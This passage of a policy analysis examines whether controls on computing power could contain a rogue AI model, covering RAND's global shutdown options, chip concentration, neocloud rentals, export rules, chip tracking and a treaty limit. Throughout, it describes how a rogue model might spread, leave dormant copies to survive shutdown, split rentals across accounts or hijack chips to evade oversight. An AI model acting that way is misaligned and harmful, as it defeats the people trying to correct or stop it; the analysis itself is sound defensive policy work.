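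Others disputed that the July agents had gone rogue. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," said Vishal Misra of Columbia University, who blamed extremely lax security in the test environments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack a case of negligence. If they are right, better security could prevent many such incidents. But their explanation doesn't change how dangerous a more capable swarm would be after an equally careless mistake, or how many chips it could use.

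Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that two leaders of competing companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, welcomed the proposal. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to want someone else to set the rules, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is right. Amodei's range of six to 12 months corresponds to March to September 2027.

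### What remains after a model has spread

If a rogue model reached machines all over the world, the remaining options would be much worse than closing a customer's account. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumed that the AI was spreading globally and threatened the survival of the government or of humanity.

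The most destructive measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. The pulse from one explosion would be strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centers might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

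The second measure is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer considered at three levels:

- The largest network operators could withdraw the routes that tell other networks where to send traffic. Nearly all of them would have to act at once, and many are outside the United States.
- The operators of the 13 root servers, the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators are based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
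- Governments could physically disconnect the places where networks join. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest, along with important undersea cables, might disrupt most traffic. More than 1,000 smaller exchange points would remain, as would satellites and companies' private cables.

Any of these measures would at best contain the AI. Copies already running on servers would keep running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

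The third measure uses other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power, while a "hunter/killer" AI would try to delete the rogue copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but they don't exist yet and people might lose control of them too. Their main advantage is hardware, since the hunter could use whole data centers while the rogue AI might have to search for computing power on scattered devices. Concentrated ownership would help, because a government could get a very large number of machines for defense by asking a few companies.

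Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, which Vermeer notes would probably be better whenever officials can identify specific targets. To identify them, officials need to know where the model is running, which is easier to find out at a large cloud than across hundreds of small hosts.

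*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) puts local and global measures on one scale. For an AI that deliberately resists control, the response would start with closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. At the next level, governments would shut down parts of the network and cut off the AI's access to computing infrastructure. At the highest, they would shut down critical infrastructure such as power and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. The more precisely officials can cut off computing power, the less often they would face that last step.

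All of these plans could come too late. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and recommend that governments improve their tracking of computing resources. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack also emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it.

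Containment also has to last until someone has removed the threat. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI may leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when governments restore normal service. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, saying that shutting down servers stops working once an AI can reliably replicate. That is too pessimistic, since fewer servers still means fewer running copies, but shutdowns may indeed fail to eliminate every copy. Ergo's weights fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive, which can store them without AI chips or electricity.

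## Is inference becoming more concentrated, and would controls scatter it?

A few AI developers are using a growing share of the world's computing power, even as more companies rent out chips. A strict control on the largest clouds would push some of the forbidden work to smaller providers. Moving would cost customers little, but in late 2026 the smaller providers have few chips to spare.

### Big spenders and fast growers

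The five hyperscalers' share of AI chips rose to 71% by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's figures show their capital expenditure still growing, from $140.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI projects $770 billion for the whole of 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Few other companies can spend on that scale, and the hyperscalers may not be able to keep funding it from their own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or spend less.

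Individual sites are also getting very large. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.5 million H100e, more than Oracle owned in total at the end of 2025. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

The leading labs have grown faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead. Suppose that two labs together use 20% of the world's AI computing power, that they quadruple their capacity every year, and that the world's total triples. Their share is then:

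share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. The same assumptions also determine how fast everyone else can grow:

| Year | Two labs' share | Growth of everyone else's capacity that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 2.75-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

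In the sixth year the labs would need more chips than the world has, so one of the growth rates would have to change before then. The result also depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If the labs grew 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would take more than 14 years to reach 80%. The starting share of 20% is the high end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. If they started from the low end, 15%, they would have 63% after five years.

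Newer figures suggest the labs are still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. These rates aren't directly comparable, because chip rents rose in 2026, so a dollar bought less time on a given chip.

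Cost is the most likely limit on the labs' growth. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's spending on chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US economic output. Once the labs had taken over most of the capacity that others use today, they could keep quadrupling their own capacity only if that spending more than doubled every year.

The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic concentrates the use of chips more than their ownership, because both labs rent most of the chips they use, some of them from neoclouds. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes contracts of four to five years in which an AI lab rents 50 or 100 megawatts at once, or about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These contracts make up a very large part of the neocloud market. A neocloud can therefore double in size without adding any chips that a new customer could rent.

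Newer hardware probably adds to the concentration. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, much faster than the world's computing power. An owner who bought nothing that year kept the same capacity, but its share of the world total fell by 78%. If the largest buyers get most of the new systems, they gain more than you would estimate by counting H100e.

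### What spreads capacity out?

The number of GPU clouds has grown quickly. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) tracks 323 providers, up from 209 in the previous edition and 124 in an early SemiAnalysis survey. Part of the increase may come from a more thorough search. The count includes hyperscalers, and a provider with a few hundred chips counts as much as CoreWeave. But the number of companies still matters to a regulator, who would have to find, inform and inspect each one.

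In July 2026, Compute Exchange, a start-up that matches buyers and sellers of GPU capacity, opened a marketplace for used GPUs, mainly H100s and older A100s. Buyers have asked for hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Compute Exchange hasn't published how many it has sold.

Resale can move existing chips from large owners to small ones. Someone who bought 10,000 used H100s would have enough to meet METR's benchmark for a large rogue population, and no cloud provider could cut off access by closing an account. The buyer would still need a building with about 11 megawatts of power. The chip shortage probably keeps the resale market small for now, since some owners have renewed H100 rentals through 2028 instead of selling the chips.

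Governments have paid for their own computing centers, but these are tiny by comparison. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400. Together they would make up about 0.15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Subsidies for private owners could matter more, but they may end up helping large companies.

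Hardware is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the money that buys 1,000 H100e today would buy about 7,300 in five years. Every buyer benefits, so this doesn't change anyone's share, but it lets a small group run more inference, which is what matters if the aim is to keep one particular model from running.

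### Has the fall in AI shares reached the neoclouds?

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. If demand for chips fell too, neoclouds could be the first owners to suffer, because their profit margins are thin. McKinsey cites reports that GPU rental businesses keep only 14% to 16% of revenue after labor, power and chip depreciation. If customers use less than 80% of a neocloud's capacity, its returns disappear. Struggling neoclouds might then sell chips, merge or accept customers they would otherwise refuse.

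Rents show no sign of this so far. A one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. By mid-October 2026, an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74, up 4.6% in 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $1.70 and $2.74 figures measure different kinds of rental, so they don't give an exact growth rate. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 and H200 rents were still rising in the week to November 28, and that only the B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, became cheaper.

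Share prices are a poor guide to the state of this market. In the spring, investors were already selling CoreWeave and Nebius while the rents they could charge were rising. But rents don't measure whether lenders have become more cautious, and a neocloud that can't borrow can't grow even if all its chips are in use. The only documented freeze in lending had a different cause, with banks suspending some loans after new export rules in November. Compute Exchange's resale figures are from July and September, before the worst of the fall.

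### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Governments have little experience of controlling inference, but China has tried to stop Bitcoin mining, another kind of computing that can run almost anywhere. Miners use specialized chips to make the enormous number of guesses the currency depends on. When the Chinese government began a crackdown in May 2021, China had about 44% of the world's mining power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research center. The center maps mining using data from mining pools, in which miners combine their efforts and share the earnings.

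By July the measured Chinese share was zero. The world's mining power roughly halved, then recovered by about December as miners shipped their machines abroad and others expanded. The American share rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August.

Then in September, China's measured share jumped from zero to 22%, and it was still 21% in January 2022. Miners couldn't have added that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought many had probably kept working through the summer and hidden their locations by routing their connections through other countries. The world total was back near its old level, so Chinese mining was running at about half its rate before the ban.

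Inference could scatter in a similar way. Separate copies of a model can work independently, as mining machines do, and customers don't much care where the chips are. The ban also shows that early figures can mislead, since a government that looked only at the July data would have concluded that the ban had worked completely.

Hardware owners have very different incentives, however. A mining machine can only mine, so a Chinese miner had to move it, hide it or lose most of its value. The owner of an AI chip can obey a ban on one model and rent the chip to someone else. Few hosts would have a strong reason to break the law, especially when they have more customers than chips.

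Customers, however, can move much faster than miners could, because they need to move only the model, not the chips, and that takes minutes. They are also harder to detect. China banned all mining, so any running mine an inspector found was a violation, but an inspector learns almost nothing from finding a busy AI server. There is also no measurement of total inference comparable to the one for mining, where anyone can estimate the world's total mining power from how quickly miners find valid answers. That estimate made it obvious by the end of 2021 that the mining industry as a whole had survived the ban.

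### Chinese AI companies and rented chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded partly by renting the same chips in other countries, which was generally legal until recently.

On November 19, 2026, four years after the first restrictions, the Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule that it said should stop customers from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule overlaps with the Remote Access Security Act but didn't need a vote in Congress.

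Nobody has published a good estimate of how much capacity Chinese companies were renting, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure. The best clue, though indirect, is the $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that research firm's findings. At $2.74 an hour each, that would pay for about 520,000 H100s for one year, or 105,000 for five. Some of that business may have had nothing to do with Chinese customers, since the rule also made it harder to send chips to five other countries.

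Whether inference scatters depends partly on the rule's details. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chip exporters and owners need a license if they know a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies whether the data center belongs to a hyperscaler or a small neocloud. Operators that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

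"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total for all covered customers in one data center, or in a group of data centers that work as one.

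That is very little for training a leading model but quite a lot for inference. With H200s, which count the same as H100s under this measure, 94 eight-chip servers would stay within the limit. By the earlier estimate, they could run about 24,000 agents on Ergo. A Chinese company could apparently also rent 750 chips at each of 20 unconnected data centers, as long as none of them had other Chinese customers. Splitting the chips this way would make training slow and awkward but wouldn't hurt inference, so a threshold of this kind gives customers a reason to spread out. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train at home and run inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

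The rule may scatter customers but leave fewer companies owning the data centers they use. It adds license requirements for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States. American hyperscalers can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian neocloud has to wait for a license.

This case is closer to inference than bitcoin is, because it involves the same chips and often the same models. It shows that customers will move when a rule leaves them somewhere legal to go. It is weaker evidence about concealment, because the Chinese companies were often well-funded businesses that could sign ordinary contracts, and most had no need to deceive their hosts. A rogue model would have to hide what it was doing, as would anyone running a model that every host had to refuse.

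### Would moving be expensive?

Customers of a closed model can't run it elsewhere, so to leave they would have to switch to an open-weight model that is some months behind. A customer who already runs an open-weight model on rented chips can move easily, and would usually save money by leaving a hyperscaler.

| Where | Price of one H100 for an hour | What the price measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $12.29 | List price |
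| Google | $11.68 | List price |
| Hyperscalers in general | $7.40 | Approximate index level |
| 34 providers | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| Neoclouds | $2.74 | Completed rentals |
| RunPod's community market | $1.99 | List price |
| Cheapest marketplaces and small clouds | $1.38 | Lowest listing |

All of these prices are from 2026. The list prices for Amazon, Google and RunPod are from Keenable's *Discounted H100s cluster near $1.50–$2.25 per GPU-hour*, and the lowest listing is from IntuitionLabs' *Data center GPU pricing 2026* (2026). The general hyperscaler figure is from *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to a price index, which describes the figure as a ceiling. Large customers usually negotiate lower prices, so the real gap between hyperscalers and neoclouds is narrower than the table suggests. The cheapest rentals can also come with weaker guarantees.

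At these prices, a server with eight H100s costs about $98 an hour from Amazon and $22 from a typical neocloud. Clouds charge for data that leaves their network, at roughly 9 to 12 cents per gigabyte in Keenable's examples. A customer moving from Amazon to a neocloud would pay $48 to $66 to copy out Ergo's 550 gigabytes of weights, and would recover that within an hour. The customer could avoid even that charge by downloading an open-weight model again from somewhere else. After the move, a busy server would produce about 60 megabytes of text an hour, which costs less than a cent to send.

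Many customers stay with hyperscalers even though leaving is cheap, because their data and other software are often in the same cloud, their contracts may run for years, and some trust a large company's security more. These reasons matter much less to someone whose model a hyperscaler won't run.

### Is there room for the people who leave?

The harder part would be finding chips. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, and half of the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and some renters were dividing their clusters and subletting the pieces. The shortage hadn't eased by September, when Nanos and colleagues wrote that GPU supply had "gone to zero". That month, the head of Compute Exchange said the company had enough inventory to fill at most about 40% of the volume its customers requested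 (Gillin, 2026, *Compute Exchange adds GPU inventory manager to simplify AI infrastructure purchases*).

Marketplaces couldn't absorb many people either. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* lists only 15 Vast.ai offers on November 14 for one version of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. One offer can include several cards, though.

Suppose a control drove away a tenth of the work that customers run on Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. By the earlier upper estimate of their rentable capacity, that work would need 860,000 H100e. CoreWeave and the other neoclouds owned perhaps 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and nearly all of it was in use. To fit the new work in, they would have to displace about a third of their existing customers' work.

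Neoclouds could still make room, though, because a control doesn't destroy any chips. The hyperscalers would have 860,000 H100e to rent to someone else. Lawful neocloud customers who had been unable to get enough capacity from the hyperscalers could move to them, and the customers the hyperscalers had refused could take their places. Long contracts would slow this exchange, and neoclouds would charge more while it lasted. But a customer who had been paying $7 or more per hour for an H100 could outbid most neocloud customers and still pay less than before.

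Small customers wouldn't have to wait for any of this. A single server sometimes becomes available even in a severe shortage, and one server is enough to run a copy of Ergo. A shortage therefore does more to slow a large business's move elsewhere than to stop someone from running one forbidden model.

The shortage may not last. For now, Epoch AI roughly estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold. If demand slowed while the data centers now under construction kept opening, neoclouds would have idle servers and loans to repay. They would then have less reason to turn away a customer who pays in advance and won't explain what the servers are for.

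## What could reach the capacity outside the largest firms?

Rules on chip makers could reach more computing power than rules on the large clouds. Epoch AI estimates that four American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) designed about 97% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, while the five hyperscalers owned 71%. Rules that start with the chip makers could therefore follow chips to neoclouds and small hosts. Regulators would learn where the chips are but not what they are running, and the rules would do little about old chips and gaming cards.

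A government could also place duties on any of the other businesses that deal with small owners. Marketplaces find them customers, payment services handle the money, and landlords and power companies supply space and electricity for their machines.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | How it works | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and registries | Buyers of new data center chips | Sellers and owners report who has the chips | Unreported resales, gaming cards |
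| Location checks | Owners of chips with the right software | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Misuse of a chip that is where it should be |
| Duties on marketplaces and brokers | Their renters | Identity checks and usage limits | Decentralized networks, split accounts, break-ins |
| Duties on payment services | Anyone who pays for computing | Banks and exchanges block or report payments | Stolen computing, people using their own chips |
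| Duties on landlords and power companies | Large sites, whoever owns the chips | They report big tenants and big loads | Small sites, break-ins |
| Mandatory monitored sites | Every cluster above a set size | Owners move their chips to places with inspectors | Small clusters, countries that don't join |

### Following chips after the first sale

A chip maker knows who bought a chip but not necessarily who has it now. Nvidia recorded the chips that smugglers took to China as ordinary sales to other buyers. A useful registry would have to include later sales and moves.

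*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a license that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good compliance record could avoid the license if they reported every resale and relocation. Inspectors would check the records against the chips on site, aided by tamper-evident cameras. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, officials would verify its disposal to prevent secret resale.

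Under a simpler registry, only owners above a certain size would report their holdings. That would identify the owners of much of the 3.3 million H100e that Epoch AI can't attribute. Against a rogue model, the main benefit would be faster warnings. If officials learned which software flaw the model was using to break in, they could alert every large owner the same day instead of first having to find hundreds of companies.

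Neither kind of registry would tell officials which owner the model was renting from.

### How do location checks work?

A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 3 milliseconds, it is no more than 300 kilometers away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it arrive sooner. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds therefore isn't in China, unless someone has extracted its key and is answering from another machine.

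Real networks add delays, so the location estimates are rough. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to be accurate to within tens to hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to identify the country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, as estimating an accuracy of about 20 miles at best.

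Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software estimates a chip's location from the server's own data and from signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were a GB300, 100,000 would equal only 250,000 H100e, or about 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

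Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), adds that Nvidia hasn't made clear whether it applies to older equipment, and that the tool can't switch chips off remotely. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers to check that chips are still where they should be.

These location checks are meant to detect smuggled chips. If a rogue model rented servers from a neocloud in Malaysia, every chip would stay in its approved place and the checks would come back normal. The software also monitors how the chips are running, which might help an owner notice work on a chip that should be idle, but it wouldn't identify the model.

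### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main attempt to write location checks into US law, was introduced in May 2025 and has progressed slowly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill in Congress, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia later decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least when chip owners cooperate.

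*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. Negotiators had not yet released the final text. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the attached bill will probably become law.

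An earlier version, offered by Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives an idea of what the act may contain. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country. The department could accept any of several methods:

- regular audits at the customer's site
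- statements from a trusted company, usually an American one, that it still has all the chips
- location checks by signal delay
- any other method that gives the department enough confidence

The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, but it wouldn't have to. The amendment doesn't direct the department to require an off switch or physical changes to chips.

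The amendment doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, which has 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI. About 10% more is in China. The act would therefore apply mainly to the remaining 18%, which includes many of the foreign neoclouds that are hardest for US officials to identify. It would not cover American neoclouds and marketplaces, or any gaming cards.

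*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, criticizes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version calls for "periodic" inspections, which could give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. It also gives the Commerce Department a year to require the first security mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill, and improved ones might take four years. The committee's version requires the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they can't confirm, but Huizenga's later text says only that the rule "may" do so.

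### Marketplaces, brokers and payment services

Vast.ai checks the identity of its hosts but asks renters for only an email address and a deposit. A government could require marketplaces to also identify any renter who spends more than a set amount, say $1,000 a month. At $2 an hour per chip, someone renting a server with eight H100s would reach that threshold in about two and a half days, while a hobbyist renting one gaming card at 50 cents an hour would stay under it even if the card ran all month.

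A renter could get around the spending limit by splitting the rental among accounts. Renting one server for a full month costs about $11,700, so 12 accounts could take turns renting it. A fleet of 10,000 H100s would need about 14,600 accounts, and a marketplace should be able to notice so many new customers running similar software. Spending limits would therefore be more effective against a large rogue population than against a single copy.

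Brokers need a further duty because they can put several companies between a chip's owner and its user, so an owner who found something suspicious might know only the broker's name. Each company in the chain would have to record its customer's identity and give it to investigators when asked. Some US export licenses already include a similar requirement, under which the exporter must list the customers in China and several other countries who will use the chips remotely.

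These measures cover little hardware. Excluding io.net, whose total is doubtful, the marketplaces and networks have at most about 55,000 H100e. A rogue model would need nearly a fifth of that to meet METR's benchmark of 10,000 H100e, so identity checks on marketplaces alone would mainly push it toward neoclouds. To prevent that, the same duties would have to apply to every company that rents out chips.

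On a decentralized network like Akash, no company decides who can rent, but payments still pass through businesses that a government can regulate. The exchanges where providers sell the cryptocurrency they earn could refuse to serve providers that accept anonymous renters. Akash's blockchain also records leases, so if investigators knew which account a rogue model was using, they could find the providers it had paid.

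Payment duties cover more kinds of site than marketplace duties do, because banks handle payments to both hyperscalers and tiny hosts. But a bank sees only who paid whom and how much, so a payment from a company secretly run by a rogue model would look like any other start-up's cloud bill. If the model breaks into computers instead of renting them, there is no payment for a bank to see.

### Landlords and power companies

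A data center landlord knows how much space and power each tenant uses. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 11 megawatts, and a power company would have to plan for a load that large. Reporting duties on landlords and power companies could reveal large clusters that their owners had failed to register. These duties would also reach owners who bought their chips secondhand or from smugglers.

If the duty applied to every site above 1 megawatt, it would reveal clusters of more than about 900 H100e. A government could lower the limit, but it would then also get reports about factories and supermarkets. Electricity data doesn't distinguish AI chips from bitcoin mining machines or ordinary servers, so somebody would have to visit many of these sites.

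Landlords and power companies are unusual in that they can shut off a site even if the chips' owner refuses to help or has lost control of the machines. A shutoff would also affect every other customer at the site, so officials would need good evidence before ordering one. If a rogue model hijacked chips at a lawful data center, the power use would probably seem normal, since the landlord expects the chips to be busy.

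### A treaty with a limit of 16 H100s

The most far-reaching proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Member countries would have to move every cluster with more than 16 H100e to declared sites, where inspectors would monitor how owners used the chips. Officials would also track new chips from the factory onward. People could keep using existing AI models, but the treaty would strictly limit the training of new ones.

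Sixteen H100s are only two ordinary servers. The number of clusters just within the limit that would add up to METR's benchmark is:

10,000 H100e ÷ 16 H100e per cluster = 625 clusters

Higher limits would leave much larger clusters unmonitored. The table compares several limits, including the one of about 760 H100s in the US rule on remote access from November 2026 (described by Morrison Foerster). Its figures are calculated as if each site held as much as the limit allows.

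| Limit per site (H100e) | Sites needed for 10,000 H100e | Power per site | Agents on Ergo per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,100 kW | 32,000 |
| 760 | 14 | 840 kW | 24,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 110 kW | 3,100 |
| 16 | 625 | 18 kW | 512 |

The limit of 16 H100e suits training much better than inference. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, the draft's ceiling for training a new model. But two servers with eight H200s each also count as 16 H100e, and they have enough memory to run even Kimi K3. Three such clusters could run 1,200 agents on Ergo, the number that used the message board before the July attack on Hugging Face. If each agent needed 50 times as much hardware, the 1,200 agents would need about 120 clusters.

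Newer chips widen this gap. Six of Nvidia's B300s fit within the limit if it counts arithmetic speed, but Li estimates that they could do as much agent work as roughly 80 H100s. A limit meant to restrict inference would also have to account for memory and links.

Even so, the treaty would make it far harder for a rogue model to find chips, because fewer would be unmonitored. Suppose that 1% of the world's 20 million H100e stayed in small clusters. A rogue model would need 5% of them to reach 10,000 H100e, whereas today it would need less than 0.2% of the capacity that hyperscalers don't own. Monitored sites would hold the other 19.8 million H100e, and inspectors would have to keep leakage there below about 0.05% to stop the model from getting 10,000 H100e from those sites alone.

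Hendrycks and colleagues would leave chips where they are and rely on tracking and on changes to firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. The firmware could require a new digital authorization from time to time and disable the chip without it. It could also block connections to chips that aren't on an approved list, or prevent the chip from switching between training and inference without permission.

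Periodic authorization would be the most useful of these features against a rogue model. If officials knew that intruders had taken over certain chips, they could let the chips' authorization lapse without finding the building or getting the owner's help. But a chip that the model rented from a law-abiding company would keep its authorization until somebody discovered the problem. Limits on connections would help less, since most open-weight models can run on a single server.

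The uranium comparison also fits training better than inference. Hendrycks and colleagues support it with a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used for AI models and their benchmark scores. This suggests that people without many chips can't create a leading model, but it doesn't show that they can't run a copy of one.

Their proposal is also less ambitious than the treaty. It is meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and they say the firmware features would reduce smuggling without providing perfect security. They expect satellite images to reveal undeclared data centers, but the images wouldn't reveal two servers in an office.

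### Chips already sold

Governments can attach conditions to a new chip before the buyer gets it. After that, they have to find the owner and persuade or force them to cooperate. New firmware can add some features to older chips, but an owner who wants to avoid monitoring won't install it. Chip makers could withhold technical support and software updates from these owners, but the chips would keep running with the software they already have.

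Huizenga's text covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, so its rules could also apply to a used chip when the owner sells it. Chips that stay with their current owners would remain outside this requirement.

Old chips do lose importance quickly as the total grows. If the world's stock grows g-fold a year and officials track every new chip, the untracked share after t years is:

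untracked share = 1 ÷ g^t

At Li's growth rates of 2.6-fold a year for computing power and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run agents, the untracked share would fall as follows, though Epoch AI expects the second rate to slow:

| Years after tracking begins | Share of computing power | Share of capacity to run agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 22% |
| 2 | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 1% |

Within three years, tracking new chips could give a government a good view of most AI work. It would help much less in stopping one rogue model, which could still run on older, untracked chips. If tracking had begun at the end of 2025, the untracked stock would have been 20 million H100e, or 2,000 times METR's benchmark. That stock would shrink as chips break and owners retire them, but some H100s, which first went on sale in 2022, are under rental contracts through 2028.

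At 2.6-fold growth a year, waiting an extra six months also leaves about 60% more chips untracked. That makes Rehman's complaint about the longer deadline more serious than it might seem.

Gaming cards are even harder to track. There may be 150 million in use, and shops sold many of them without recording the buyers. A registry limited to cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory would have to include about 4.5 million, compared with the 323 cloud providers that SemiAnalysis tracks. It would also leave out Macs with large memories. Few of these machines can run a leading model at a useful speed, so a registry would probably cost far more than it was worth.

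### Privacy, cost and who gains

Privacy is a weaker objection to registries and location checks than to controls that read what people ask a model. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring training runs. Location checks don't read prompts. But identity checks would end anonymous rental above the spending limit, including for journalists or dissidents with good reasons to want it. Fleet Intelligence also gives Nvidia data on how its customers' machines are running, which a foreign company may not want to share with an American supplier.

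Compliance has fixed costs, which fall hardest on small companies. If meeting the rules cost every provider $500,000 a year, a neocloud with 50,000 H100e would pay $10 per H100e. A provider with 500 would pay $1,000, or about 6% of the most it could earn from each chip at $2 an hour. GPU rental businesses keep only 14% to 16% of revenue after their main costs, so the small provider would lose more than a third of what it keeps. A government could exempt small providers, but that would leave out some of the capacity it was trying to reach. It could avoid this by paying for their software and inspections instead.

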